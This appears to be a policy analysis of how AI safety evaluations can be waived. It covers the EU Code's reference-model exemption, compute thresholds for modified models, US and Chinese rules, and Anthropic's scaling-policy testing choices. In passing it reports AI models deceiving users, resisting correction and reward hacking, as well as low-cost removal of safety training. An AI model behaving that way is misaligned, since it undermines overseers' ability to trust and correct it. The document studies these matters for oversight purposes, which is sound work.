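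The status mainly exempts the provider from having other people check its results. The provider must still identify and estimate the risks, run state-of-the-art evaluations that include open-ended testing, decide whether the risks are acceptable, install safeguards, and report serious incidents. The general principle of proportionality may justify less depth in some of this work, but no provision excuses the provider from evaluating the model altogether.

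The provider has to justify its claim in the report to the AI Office by explaining how the reference model meets the criteria that apply to it and how the new model meets the other criteria.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a provider has a reference model that it has fully assessed, and a new model with these invented scores:

| Benchmark | Reference | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | 70 | 68 | −2 |
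| Biology | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Cyber | 35 | 37 | +2 |

The new model passes the score comparison for biology because its general score is lower and its biology score is equal. The provider must still check for new risk scenarios and known differences. In practice, the provider would also need chemical, radiological and nuclear benchmarks, because the Code treats all four kinds of weapon as one risk.

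For cyberattacks, the new model doesn't qualify unless the provider can show that the two extra points are immaterial, for example because they came from tasks ordinary hacking software already performs. If it can't, outside evaluators must test the model for cyber risk, though not for biology. The provider must also give six-monthly updates if the model is among its most capable, because the waiver for those updates requires the status for every identified risk. Nothing in the table supports an exemption for loss of control or manipulation.

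The safety margin complicates both results. Suppose each score is the percentage of correct answers to 200 questions. If the two sets of results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two scores as fractions and n is the number of questions. For the cyber scores this comes to about 4.8 points, so a 95% confidence interval for the true gap runs from 7.4 points in the reference's favour to 11.4 in the new model's. The tie in biology is no more precise, and the new model could really be almost 10 points better.

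A careful provider would therefore ask whether a 10-point gain in biology would matter. If it would, the provider needs a more precise measurement before claiming the status. Narrowing the interval to two points either way would take about 4,600 questions. Giving both models the same questions should reduce that number, because they tend to get the same ones wrong.

The comparison depends on elicitation effort as well as sample size. If engineers spent a month eliciting the reference model's hacking ability and an afternoon eliciting the new model's, the new model would look weaker than it is. The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation for these benchmarks, which should limit this problem if the provider puts equal effort into both models.

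The Code also seems to permit the provider to use one reference for biology and another for cyber, since it defines a safe reference "with regard to a systemic risk". If the provider used an older model that scored 72 in general and 38 in cyber as the cyber reference, the new model would pass that comparison too. But a new model that matched one reference in biology and another in cyber could combine skills that neither reference had together.

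### When the reference loses its status

A reference model can lose its status when new evidence suggests that its risks are not acceptable. Within six months, the provider of any model that relied on it must either find another safe reference model that its own model matches or treat its model as subject to the whole Code. The second option includes completing all the work that the provider skipped or reduced.

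Six months is generous for one evaluation. The Code sets out 20 business days as enough time for most tests, and gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search for evaluators. The search and the test would together take about eight weeks. A provider with several affected models might need longer, especially if its rivals were trying to hire the same evaluators.

The newer model can stay on the market in the meantime, provided its own risks remain acceptable. This is reasonable if the reference model lost its status because of a fault that the newer model clearly lacks, but harder to defend if both models probably share it. A provider that updated its models as often as OpenAI updated ChatGPT in 2026 could retire the newer model before the six months ran out, without outsiders ever having tested it.

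The Code partly covers this case. A serious incident involving a similar model can require the provider to update its risk report, and the Code counts safe reference models as similar. The provider may therefore have to look at the newer model again well before the six months end.

It is less clear whether a similarly safe model can become a reference for the next one. If it can, small increases could add up. Five successive models that each gained two "immaterial" points in cyber would raise the score from 35 to 45. The six-month rule refers to completing exempted parts of the full assessment, which suggests that a similarly safe model has not finished that assessment and so cannot be a reference. But the appendix does not expressly forbid such chains. The safest practice is to compare every successor with the original, fully assessed model.

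### References from before the Code

The Code's chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market in July 2025. All three can serve as references without having had a full assessment under the Code, if they meet the other conditions. Their developers may have tested them thoroughly under company policies, but the clause doesn't require such testing.

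The drafters presumably included the clause because no model had completed an assessment under the chapter when it appeared, so nobody could otherwise have used the comparison. A model with months of public use also has a record that a new one lacks.

That record is weak evidence about rare harms. Months without a catastrophe would be unsurprising even if a model added a 1% chance of one each year. A developer may also know of no reason for concern because it never tested its old model for some dangerous tendency. The condition about other grounds for concern can exclude a reference model with a bad record, but it does little to exclude one that nobody has examined closely.

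The damage is limited because the score condition caps the new model's measured capabilities at the level of a model from mid-2025. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so they can't qualify under this clause. The clause is more useful for small models and for companies some way behind the leaders, which also have the least money for outside testing.

### Capabilities and tendencies

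The light benchmarks in Appendix 2 measure what a model can do. That is a sensible place to start for cyberattacks, because a model that can't find software flaws is of little use to a hacker. Capability is a much poorer guide to the risk of loss of control, which also depends on whether a model deceives its users or resists correction.

Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5, for instance, did worse than the large Fable 5.2 on the company's automated tests for misaligned behaviour. If Haiku also scored lower on every capability benchmark, it would meet the score condition with Fable as its reference, despite its worse result on tendencies. Anthropic would have to consider that difference under the last condition because it knows the test results. A provider that hadn't run such tests would have no "known" difference to consider.

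The duty to evaluate the new model fills part of this gap, because those evaluations should cover the model's tendencies where they bear on the risk. But results from the two models may not be comparable. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, as saying it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative much beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, an evaluation researcher at Stanford and a vice-chair in the Code's drafting, told NPR that results vary more as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several interacting agents.

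To assess loss of control, a provider should run the same tests of behavioural tendencies on the new model and the one already assessed, with the same tools and permissions. The requirement that there be "no other reasonable grounds" for concern would be more credible if the AI Office interpreted it as requiring these tests.

### The provider judges its own case

The provider chooses the reference and the benchmarks, runs the tests, and decides whether an increase is "minor" or a difference "material". It benefits from deciding that its model qualifies, because the status saves money and lets it avoid giving outsiders access to the model. The AI Office can disagree, but the provider doesn't have to wait for its agreement before release.

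In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that this problem extends across the EU system. Providers partly define compliance and safety by their own criteria, and they need not disclose choices such as when to stop testing as separate decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. For Appendix 2, a useful version might require providers to list every benchmark they considered and the increase they would count as material, preferably before they see the scores.

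The reviewer also needs comparable evidence. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that biological evaluations are hard to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. These differences matter a great deal when the AI Office has to decide whether two companies have applied "material" equally strictly, but less when both models come from one company that used the same tests.

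The Office has the legal power to check, but its capacity to do so is more doubtful. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that since 2 August the Office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before those powers took effect. The Code's chairs had recommended expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people. They also drafted the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, so a larger number would stretch the Office further.

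### The case for a proportionate rule

Defenders of the status can point to the Code's own principles that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk and that providers need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. If an accepted model is already on the market, a second one with the same abilities gives a criminal little extra help. Outside evaluators are also scarce enough that the Code provides for companies that search for one and can't find one.

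The strength of this argument depends on who tested the reference model. In the earlier invented example, a serious fault causes an avoidable loss of $100 million, and a model that has passed only its developer's test still has about a 2.1% chance of having one. Suppose the reference is such a model and the new model shares any fault it has. An outside evaluation that costs $0.5 million and catches 60% of the faults the developer missed would prevent about $1.2 million in expected losses, so waiving it would be a mistake.

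If outsiders had already evaluated the reference and found nothing, the remaining risk would fall to about 0.84%, just above the break-even point of 0.83%. Another outside evaluation would barely be worth doing even if it used fresh methods, and would probably be a waste if it repeated the earlier ones.

The Code waives outside evaluation of the new model without requiring that the reference model had one. Outsiders may never have evaluated a reference model from before July 2025, or a later one whose provider looked for an evaluator and couldn't find one. A better rule would waive outside evaluation of the new model only if outsiders had evaluated the reference model for the same risk. This would keep the savings where the proportionality argument is strong, and would give companies a reason to have their leading models thoroughly tested.

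### What changed from the third draft

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) used the term "safe originator models". Under its commitment on risk analysis, providers were to take these models into account alongside evaluations and the context of use. Unlike "reference", "originator" suggests that the developer made the new model from the earlier one. The final conditions don't require shared weights or training, so a provider can compare two unrelated models if it knows enough about both.

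The change has advantages, because a shared origin doesn't guarantee similar behaviour and the final text requires evidence about the two models themselves. But it makes the comparison depend more on benchmark scores. The third draft's stated principles included avoiding unnecessary proxy measures and making rules robust against circumvention. Light benchmarks are a proxy, and a provider can choose them to get the result it wants. The safety margin and the condition about known differences are the main protections against this.

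### Use and enforcement so far

By early December 2026, no provider appeared to have publicly announced that it relied on the status. This is weak evidence that no provider had relied on it, because the justification goes to the AI Office in a report that need not be public, and the status can remove the duty to publish even a summary. If a company published nothing, outsiders might therefore not know why.

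Since August 2025, companies have at least been able to work from METR's public-domain template safety framework for the Code, which has a section on similarly safe or safer models (METR, 2025).

The AI Office may now know more than the public. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the Office's first formal requests to providers to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, and reports that one set of questions covered independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. A provider that had used the status to avoid outside evaluation would presumably have to say so in its answer.

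The Office has also been working on the external evaluation duty that the status waives. In July it consulted experts from 19 organisations on a system for scoring outside evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, calls such evaluators a key element in assessing and reducing systemic risk. If the Office holds that view, it has reason to interpret the waiver narrowly.

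Some company frameworks make a different comparison. Their "marginal-risk" clauses let a developer go ahead with a riskier model because a competitor has already released an unsafe one. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that in July the Office told the Code's signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Appendix 2 does not permit that argument, because its reference model must have acceptable risks, and a competitor's unsafe model does not meet that requirement however widely it is used.

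Guidance on Appendix 2 still seems to be missing. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed legal reading and a checklist for the commitment on who manages risk within a company. Providers have no comparable help in deciding how wide a safety margin must be, when an increase counts as minor, or whether one similarly safe model can serve as the reference for another.

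## Exemption by descent from another developer's model

Appendix 2 is useful only to companies that already have duties as providers of a systemic-risk model, and many companies that build on another developer's model have no such duties. They may fine-tune the model on their own data, distil it into a smaller one, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, or sell it inside a product with a new name. The result may behave differently from the model the original developer tested, so the law has to specify who, if anyone, must test it again.

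### The one-third rule

The EU AI Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply a test. A modifier becomes the provider only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original:

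modification compute > original training compute / 3

If a systemic-risk model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a company that modifies it becomes a provider at one third of that, or 10^25. A company that fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^24 operations does not take on a provider's duties, but one that uses 1.2 × 10^25 does. The Commission presumes that the modified model also poses systemic risk, so the new provider must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties, including evaluation. If the original were a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the new provider would mainly have to document its changes and the data it added.

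Modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it must use a fallback threshold. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other models it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, where 10^23 is the level above which the Commission normally regards a model as general-purpose.

| Fine-tune of the 3 × 10^25 model | Share of the original | Modifier knows the original's compute | Modifier can't know or estimate it |
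|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | one tenth | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 5 × 10^24 | one sixth | Not a provider | Provider |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | two fifths | Provider | Provider |

The company in the middle row can avoid the duties by finding out how much compute the original took. This is often easy for open-weight models, because anyone can count the weights and many developers publish the amount of training text. But the Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, which matters for fine-tunes near the threshold. If the original actually took 3.9 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 1.3 × 10^25, and even the larger fine-tune would fall below it.

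The one-third figure is only indicative, and the guidelines do not bind providers or the EU's Court of Justice. The rule does not appear to have been revised since. Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, probably in error, since the Commission's text is dated 18 July 2025.

### The original developer's later versions

The law firm Orrick points out in *EU Commission* (2025), its comparison of the draft and final guidelines, that the compute threshold applies only to anyone other than the original developer. If the original developer spent another 1.2 × 10^25 operations on training, the Commission would still consider the result the same model. A model's life begins with its large pretraining run, and every version the developer later makes from that run belongs to the same model, even if the company sells it under a new name.

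The European Commission says in its online answers about the Act that a single rule gives companies certainty "for now", because developers change their models constantly and it is hard to distinguish changes that matter from those that don't.

Under the rule, the developer must still test its new versions. It must assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. But the rule can postpone these duties. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027, and the Commission accepts that this grace period may cover a new release if it descends from an older pretraining run. Outsiders may be unable to tell which releases benefit, because this can depend on unpublished details of training.

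### Distillation, compression and repackaging

Quantisation, a common form of compression, stores each weight with less precision. It needs little or no training, so a company that only compresses a model this way will almost never reach a third of the original training compute, even if the compression weakens the model's safeguards.

Distillation is more complicated because the company usually ends up with a different set of weights. The new model's training compute includes the operations the larger model used to write private training data, but not those used to train the larger model. Suppose a company distils the 3 × 10^25 model into a new one, using 2 × 10^24 operations in all. The company has trained its own general-purpose model, so it has the ordinary documentation and copyright duties. But because the model is well below 10^25, the company has no duty to evaluate it for systemic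 risk unless the Commission designates it. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) warns that distilled models may inherit a leading system's capabilities without its guardrails. Such a model would be a strong candidate for testing.

A company that merely builds a model into a product is normally the provider of the product, while the developer remains the provider of the model. But if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that brings the model into the EU inside its own product becomes the model's provider and takes on a provider's duties.

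Customers can also fine-tune some models through the developer's API, which lets their software use a model on the developer's servers. The Commission decides case by case who has modified the model, and control of the weights may be an important factor. So if the developer keeps the weights, the fine-tuned version may count as the developer's own.

The Act also has separate rules for AI systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that a system can move into a higher risk tier when someone adapts it to a new purpose. A company that turned a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants could face new duties without doing any training. But those duties concern the tool's use in hiring, and would not normally lead anyone to check whether the model now helps people make weapons.

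### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which was vetoed, set a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. The original model had to have taken more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. For an original just above that compute level, the fine-tuning threshold was about 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's third. For one trained with 10^27 operations, it was only 3%, so the bill would have made many more modifiers of very large models responsible for them.

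Below the threshold, the original developer kept the main responsibility. Before starting to train a model, it would have needed a written procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The procedure also had to explain how the developer would assess later modifications, such as fine-tuning or the removal of safeguards.

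A copy fine-tuned with compute below the 3 × 10^25 threshold counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a cheaper fine-tune could fall into neither category. The duty to assess later modifications had no minimum cost and would have partly closed this gap in the definitions.

SB 53 has no equivalent duty to test what others might do with a model. But it requires transparency reports for "substantially modified" versions of a developer's frontier models as well as for new ones. The Act does not define the phrase, though a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. California can therefore require a new report on a version that the EU would treat as the same model.

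SB 53 requires much less when an outside party modifies a model. A start-up that uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune a downloadable frontier model has not used enough computing power of its own to be a frontier developer, so it doesn't have to file a report. The original developer doesn't have to report on a version that somebody else released, either.

The 2025 clause on distilled models in New York's RAISE Act set a $5 million minimum and affected only "large developers", which Alston & Bird describes as companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. A small company that spent $6 million distilling a rival's model would have produced a frontier model but had no obligations under the Act for it. The clause would have applied mostly to small models from the largest laboratories.

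It is uncertain whether the clause survives in the law that takes effect in January. A National Law Review article written before the final amendment became law still listed distilled models. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, written after the governor signed the amendment in March 2026, describes frontier models as foundation models defined by the computing power used to train them, a definition similar to California's.

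### China's registration route

China's requirements depend on how a service uses the model. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. A service that directly calls a model that has already been filed can use a lighter procedure, registration with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. In a January 2025 notice, the Administration counted 302 services filed by the end of 2024 and 105 applications or functions registered that year. It told companies to display the name and filing number of the model they used.

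A company that fine-tunes a filed model should not qualify for the lighter route on the notice's wording, however little compute it used, because it no longer just calls the model. China is stricter than the EU in this respect. But a registered service can behave quite differently from the filed one while calling the same model, because its operator adds instructions, documents and tools.

### Compute and changes in safety

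The EU's use of a ratio has some logic to it. If the modifier trains the same weights, their number cancels out of the usual formula for training compute:

modification compute / original compute = new tokens / original tokens

The test is therefore, roughly, whether the modifier trained the model on more than a third as much text as the original developer did. This ratio plausibly indicates how much the model could have learned, but it is a very poor guide to whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

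Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200. Meta trained the model's 70 billion weights on about 2 trillion tokens, which took roughly 8.4 × 10^23 operations. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.8 × 10^23. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, $200 rents one chip for 100 hours, which gives about 5.4 × 10^19 operations at the chip speed and utilisation that the European Commission uses in one of its examples. The researchers therefore undid the safety training with around 1/5,000 of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

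The rule can also fail in the other direction. A company might use two fifths of the original compute to teach a model several neglected languages and hardly change its dangerous abilities.

*Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training-compute threshold. Three build on existing models or their parts, by fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components or expanding a model. The fourth gives a model more compute when it answers, which adds nothing to its training compute.

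Modifiers can also split one modification into several smaller ones. The 1.2 × 10^25 fine-tune in the earlier example would exceed the threshold, but two rounds of 6 × 10^24 would each use only a fifth of the original compute. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the guidelines don't specify whether successive changes by one company count together, so the firm advises companies to keep a running total. If three companies each added 30% to the compute of the model they received, the last version would have about 2.2 times the compute of the first, and perhaps none of the three would be a provider.

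A more direct approach is to measure how the model's behaviour changed. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study for the Commission's research service, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues suggest comparing the original and modified models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. They also consider proxies such as compute and data.

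Direct comparison is better suited to assessing safety, but the result depends heavily on the choice of questions. Suppose 20 of a test's 1,000 questions ask for help with weapons. If fine-tuning makes the model answer all 20 instead of refusing, and changes nothing else, its behaviour is still the same on 98% of the test. A regulator would therefore need to score the dangerous questions separately.

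### Who tests the derivative

The best argument for the one-third rule is that companies can apply it before they start training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold is high enough to exempt most fine-tuning from the duties, which spares small firms an evaluation they could rarely afford. The rule also leaves most of the work with the original developer, who usually knows the model best and employs the specialists, and whose one thorough evaluation can serve thousands of products.

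The Commission's reason for moving the duties to the modifier when a change is above the line is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect systemic risk. This suggests that the original provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes. But Orrick finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a model when the change is below the line. The firm infers that the original provider is responsible unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. Modifiers have no duty to tell the original provider what they changed, so the provider may be responsible for a model it doesn't know exists.

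A developer can use contracts to demand reports and audit rights from commercial customers. Orrick warns that an open-source developer could lose its exemptions by adding such terms, because the Act requires an open-source licence to allow free modification and redistribution. Systemic-risk models don't get those exemptions, so their developers have less to lose by adding them. But no developer can audit everyone who downloads its model. Toh and Jain point out that a developer can detect and stop harmful fine-tuning through its own API, but has no such control over published weights.

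A modified model can also exceed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations without either company having a clear duty to report it. For example, if a modifier adds 2.5 × 10^24 operations (31%) to a model trained with 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. The modifier has stayed below the one-third line, and the original model is still below the threshold. The same can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25. The Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider, since one third is only indicative, or designate the model itself, but it would first have to learn that the model exists.

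SB 1047 sensibly addressed part of this problem. Before publishing the weights of a systemic-risk model, the developer should fine-tune a copy as a determined criminal would and test the result. One such test would cover many cheap derivatives. It wouldn't reveal faults that a later modifier introduced by accident, so a company offering a derivative of such a model to large numbers of people should also run a light evaluation of its own version. A business with many customers could afford the $20,000 assumed earlier for this evaluation. Extending the duty to every derivative would be far too expensive, because public repositories hold millions of models and testing even one million of them would cost $20 billion.

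## How developers decide which releases get a full evaluation

Developers have the same cost problem with their own releases. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic released Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The laws described so far leave the choice of tests largely to developers, so a developer's policy usually determines which models outside experts examine and which get only automated tests. Anthropic's policy is the easiest to trace because it once contained a numerical rule and the company usually lists the tests it skipped.

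### The fourfold rule

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company first ran a light evaluation comparing each model with the last one that had gone through a full evaluation. The new model needed a full evaluation of its own only if it was "notably more capable", which meant meeting at least one of two conditions:

- Its scores on automated tests in risky fields had risen as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute would raise them.
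- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation had accumulated.

A model that met neither condition needed "no further testing". The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still order a full evaluation.

Researchers measure effective compute by estimating how much more training compute the old model would have needed to match the new one's scores. For example, a developer might train a model with twice the compute of the last fully evaluated one, using methods that are 1.5 times as efficient. Effective compute would triple, and the model would be exempt. Each release is compared with the last fully evaluated model, so small gains add up. If the next release used three times that model's compute and methods twice as efficient, the increase would be sixfold and the release would need a full evaluation.

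Anthropic based the second condition on calendar time because it had no good way to measure the effect of fine-tuning and prompting. It planned to track effective compute during pretraining, so gains from later reinforcement learning might have counted only towards the six-month condition. Those gains can be large, as when abilities jumped from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss.

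A footnote in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that pace, effective compute would take about seven and a half months to quadruple (ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 0.63 years), so a developer would meet the six-month condition before the fourfold one. If progress were twice as fast, the developer would meet the fourfold condition first, in less than four months.

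For a full evaluation, Anthropic had to identify the most likely ways its model could contribute to a catastrophe and test for the necessary skills. It had to test versions without safety training, since that training can hide what a model is able to do. It also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round. If it couldn't show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold, it had to act as though the model had already crossed it. For an exempt model, Anthropic relied on the conclusion it had already reached about an older one.

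Until October 2024, the interval was three months. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its last evaluations under the old rule finished three days late and that some lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. It concluded that the short interval encouraged rushed work. In terms of the cost formula given earlier, the company accepted fewer tests in return for a higher d, the chance that a test detects a real problem. The change is worthwhile only if the extra time produces better tests.

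### Two early exemptions

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, three months after Opus 4. The model met neither condition, so the company's policy required no new tests for catastrophic risks, according to its *System Card Addendum* (2025). Anthropic still ran automated tests for these risks, along with an abridged, English-only set of misuse tests and a short alignment assessment.

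For the alignment assessment, an AI auditor built on Opus 4 held 1,160 simulated conversations with Opus 4.1, based on 290 scenarios. Opus 4.1 cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4. In separate tests, its average rate of reward hacking, or cheating on a task to get a good score, was the same as Opus 4's, but it did slightly worse on some of the tests. The fourfold rule could not have detected either change because it measured only capability.

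thezvi, in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, accepted the exemption on the ground that there has to be some threshold, since nobody would want a full round of testing for a "4.0.1". He also welcomed the voluntary tests. Both reactions seem right. The rule saved Anthropic an expensive evaluation that would probably have changed little, and the cheap tests gave some evidence that the update really was minor.

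Haiku 4.5, a small model released in October 2025, is a harder case because Anthropic used the light tests to justify lighter protections. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 both had the stricter safeguards that the company calls ASL-3. According to the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic used only automated tests to rule out the need for ASL-3, without expert red-teaming (in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model) or uplift trials. The company also skipped the usual pre-release testing by government partners because it did not consider Haiku 4.5 a frontier model.

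The main comparison was with Sonnet 4, which had the lighter safeguards:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Second long virology task | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Hard software engineering problems solved | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Hacking challenges solved, out of 32 | 15 | 22 |

Haiku did clearly better on the first virology task. Anthropic replied that Haiku's poor result on the second showed it was not reliably good at designing genetic sequences, and that the results together were enough to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. That is a reasonable reading of mixed evidence, but Haiku's score of 0.76 on the first task is close to the 0.80 that the company later treated as a sign of notable capability on these tasks. A few days of expert red-teaming would have been most useful here, since the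 result could have changed the public version's safeguards.

### From testing to reporting

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) dropped both conditions. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Version 3.0 required each report to cover every model that was public when the report was published, plus any internal model that added significant risk. Anthropic can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. When it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis.

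The old rule determined whether Anthropic had to test a model, and the new one mainly determines what it has to publish and when. Every public model now gets some coverage, which is an improvement on a rule that could require no tests. But the policy sets no minimum depth for evaluations. A Risk Report must include evaluation results for the models it covers, and automated tests alone could meet that requirement. The policy also sets no numerical threshold for "significantly more capable", so the company decides when the term applies.

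Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it prefers to require a strong argument that the risk is low. This lets evaluators drop tests that have become too easy, but also makes it harder for an outsider to show that the company should have tested a particular model more thoroughly.

Two later revisions changed the timing and the comparison. Version 3.3, from May 2026, compares a new release with every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed in a Risk Report, system card or other document. Suppose the latest report covers model A, and the company then releases a much stronger model B with a detailed system card, followed by model C, which is about as capable as B. Version 3.0 would have required another discussion for C, but version 3.3 doesn't. This avoids duplication, but a series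 of modest improvements might never require a discussion, since each model becomes the comparison for the next.

Version 3.4, from July, lets Anthropic's reports describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, because the company wanted to avoid last-minute changes to a document meant to be thorough. A model released just after one report's cut-off date could therefore wait almost seven months to appear in the next, compared with at most six under version 3.0. The wait matters most for minor releases, because Anthropic publishes a system card with each major one.

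Version 3 also exempts most Risk Reports from compulsory outside review. Anthropic must arrange a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the first condition a very high bar. It depends on AI dramatically speeding up AI research, and version 3.4 specifies that the overall rate of progress must have risen, so it would not be enough for AI tools to make up for a slowdown from other causes. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in governing Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review whether or not the condition is met.

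### What Anthropic skipped in 2026

Anthropic was already excusing models behind the frontier from uplift trials when it released Sonnet 5 in June. For chemical and biological weapons, its practice in 2026 looked like this:

| Release | Tests on the model itself | What Anthropic left out | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Automated | Expert red-teaming and uplift trials | Not beyond Mythos Preview |
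| Sonnet 5 | Automated | Expert red-teaming and uplift trials | Does not advance the frontier |
| Fable 5.1 | None needed for the underlying model | A second set of capability tests | Same model as Mythos 5.1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Automated | Not stated in the public summary | Less capable than Opus 5.5 on most tests |
| Haiku 5.5 | Automated | Tests with experts and other participants | Not at the frontier |

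The case for relying on another release's test results is strongest for Fable 5.1, because it has the same weights as Mythos 5.1. The first Fable and Mythos also shared weights. Anthropic ran the capability tests on Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards. The tests included expert red-teaming, and METR also tested the model's ability to do AI research.

The other models have different weights from the models they were compared with, so the argument for exempting them depends on their being weaker in every way that matters. If experts find that a strong model can't design a new biological weapon, a model that is no better at any of the necessary skills can't either. General scores are only indirect evidence that a model is no better at those skills.

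Sometimes the developer had not run the expensive tests on the comparison model either. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 was below the company's threshold for novel weapons partly because it was broadly as capable as Opus 4.8. But Anthropic had given Opus 4.8 only automated tests and relied on it being weaker than Claude Mythos Preview. Sonnet 5 was also weaker than the newer Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research. That gives the conclusion some support, but those tests concern a different danger. A direct comparison with a model that experts had tested for biological risks would have been clearer.

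### The dispute over Opus 4.8

Opus 4.8 drew the most detailed criticism. The LessWrong post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the model could inherit Mythos Preview's risk profile only if Mythos Preview was at least as capable on every relevant measure. Its author points out that Opus 4.8 did better on two biological tests, and doubts that Anthropic was right to skip new evaluations.

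The criticism overstates what was missing, because Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 five kinds of automated biology tests and skipped only the ones that needed human participants. The automated tests produced 21 scores each for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Opus scored lower on 16, the same on three and higher on two.

We can learn little from the three ties, because both models got the maximum score. Opus did better on two results. The first is minor, because Opus predicted the behaviour of RNA sequences only slightly better overall (0.786 to 0.768), did worse on the most important sequences and designed worse ones. The second is harder to dismiss, because Opus scored 0.457 to Mythos Preview's 0.088 on one of five criteria in a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Opus did much worse on another of the criteria (0.30 to 0.842), so it probably wasn't better at the whole task.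 Still, someone who combined the two models might do better than with either alone.

The chemical conclusion had less support. Anthropic did no chemical red-teaming on Opus 4.8 and treated the findings for Mythos Preview as an upper limit, based on the biology results and a single organic chemistry evaluation. That is thin evidence for a separate class of weapons, and a larger set of automated chemistry tests would have strengthened it with little extra effort.

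The post's second complaint is about the danger threshold for novel weapons, which version 3.3 had just redefined. Previously, a model reached it by significantly helping a capable team to develop weapons far worse than those of the past. Now a model must be able to replace scarce, world-class expertise. The author argues that the new threshold is higher, so failing to reach it does not show that Opus fell short of the old one.

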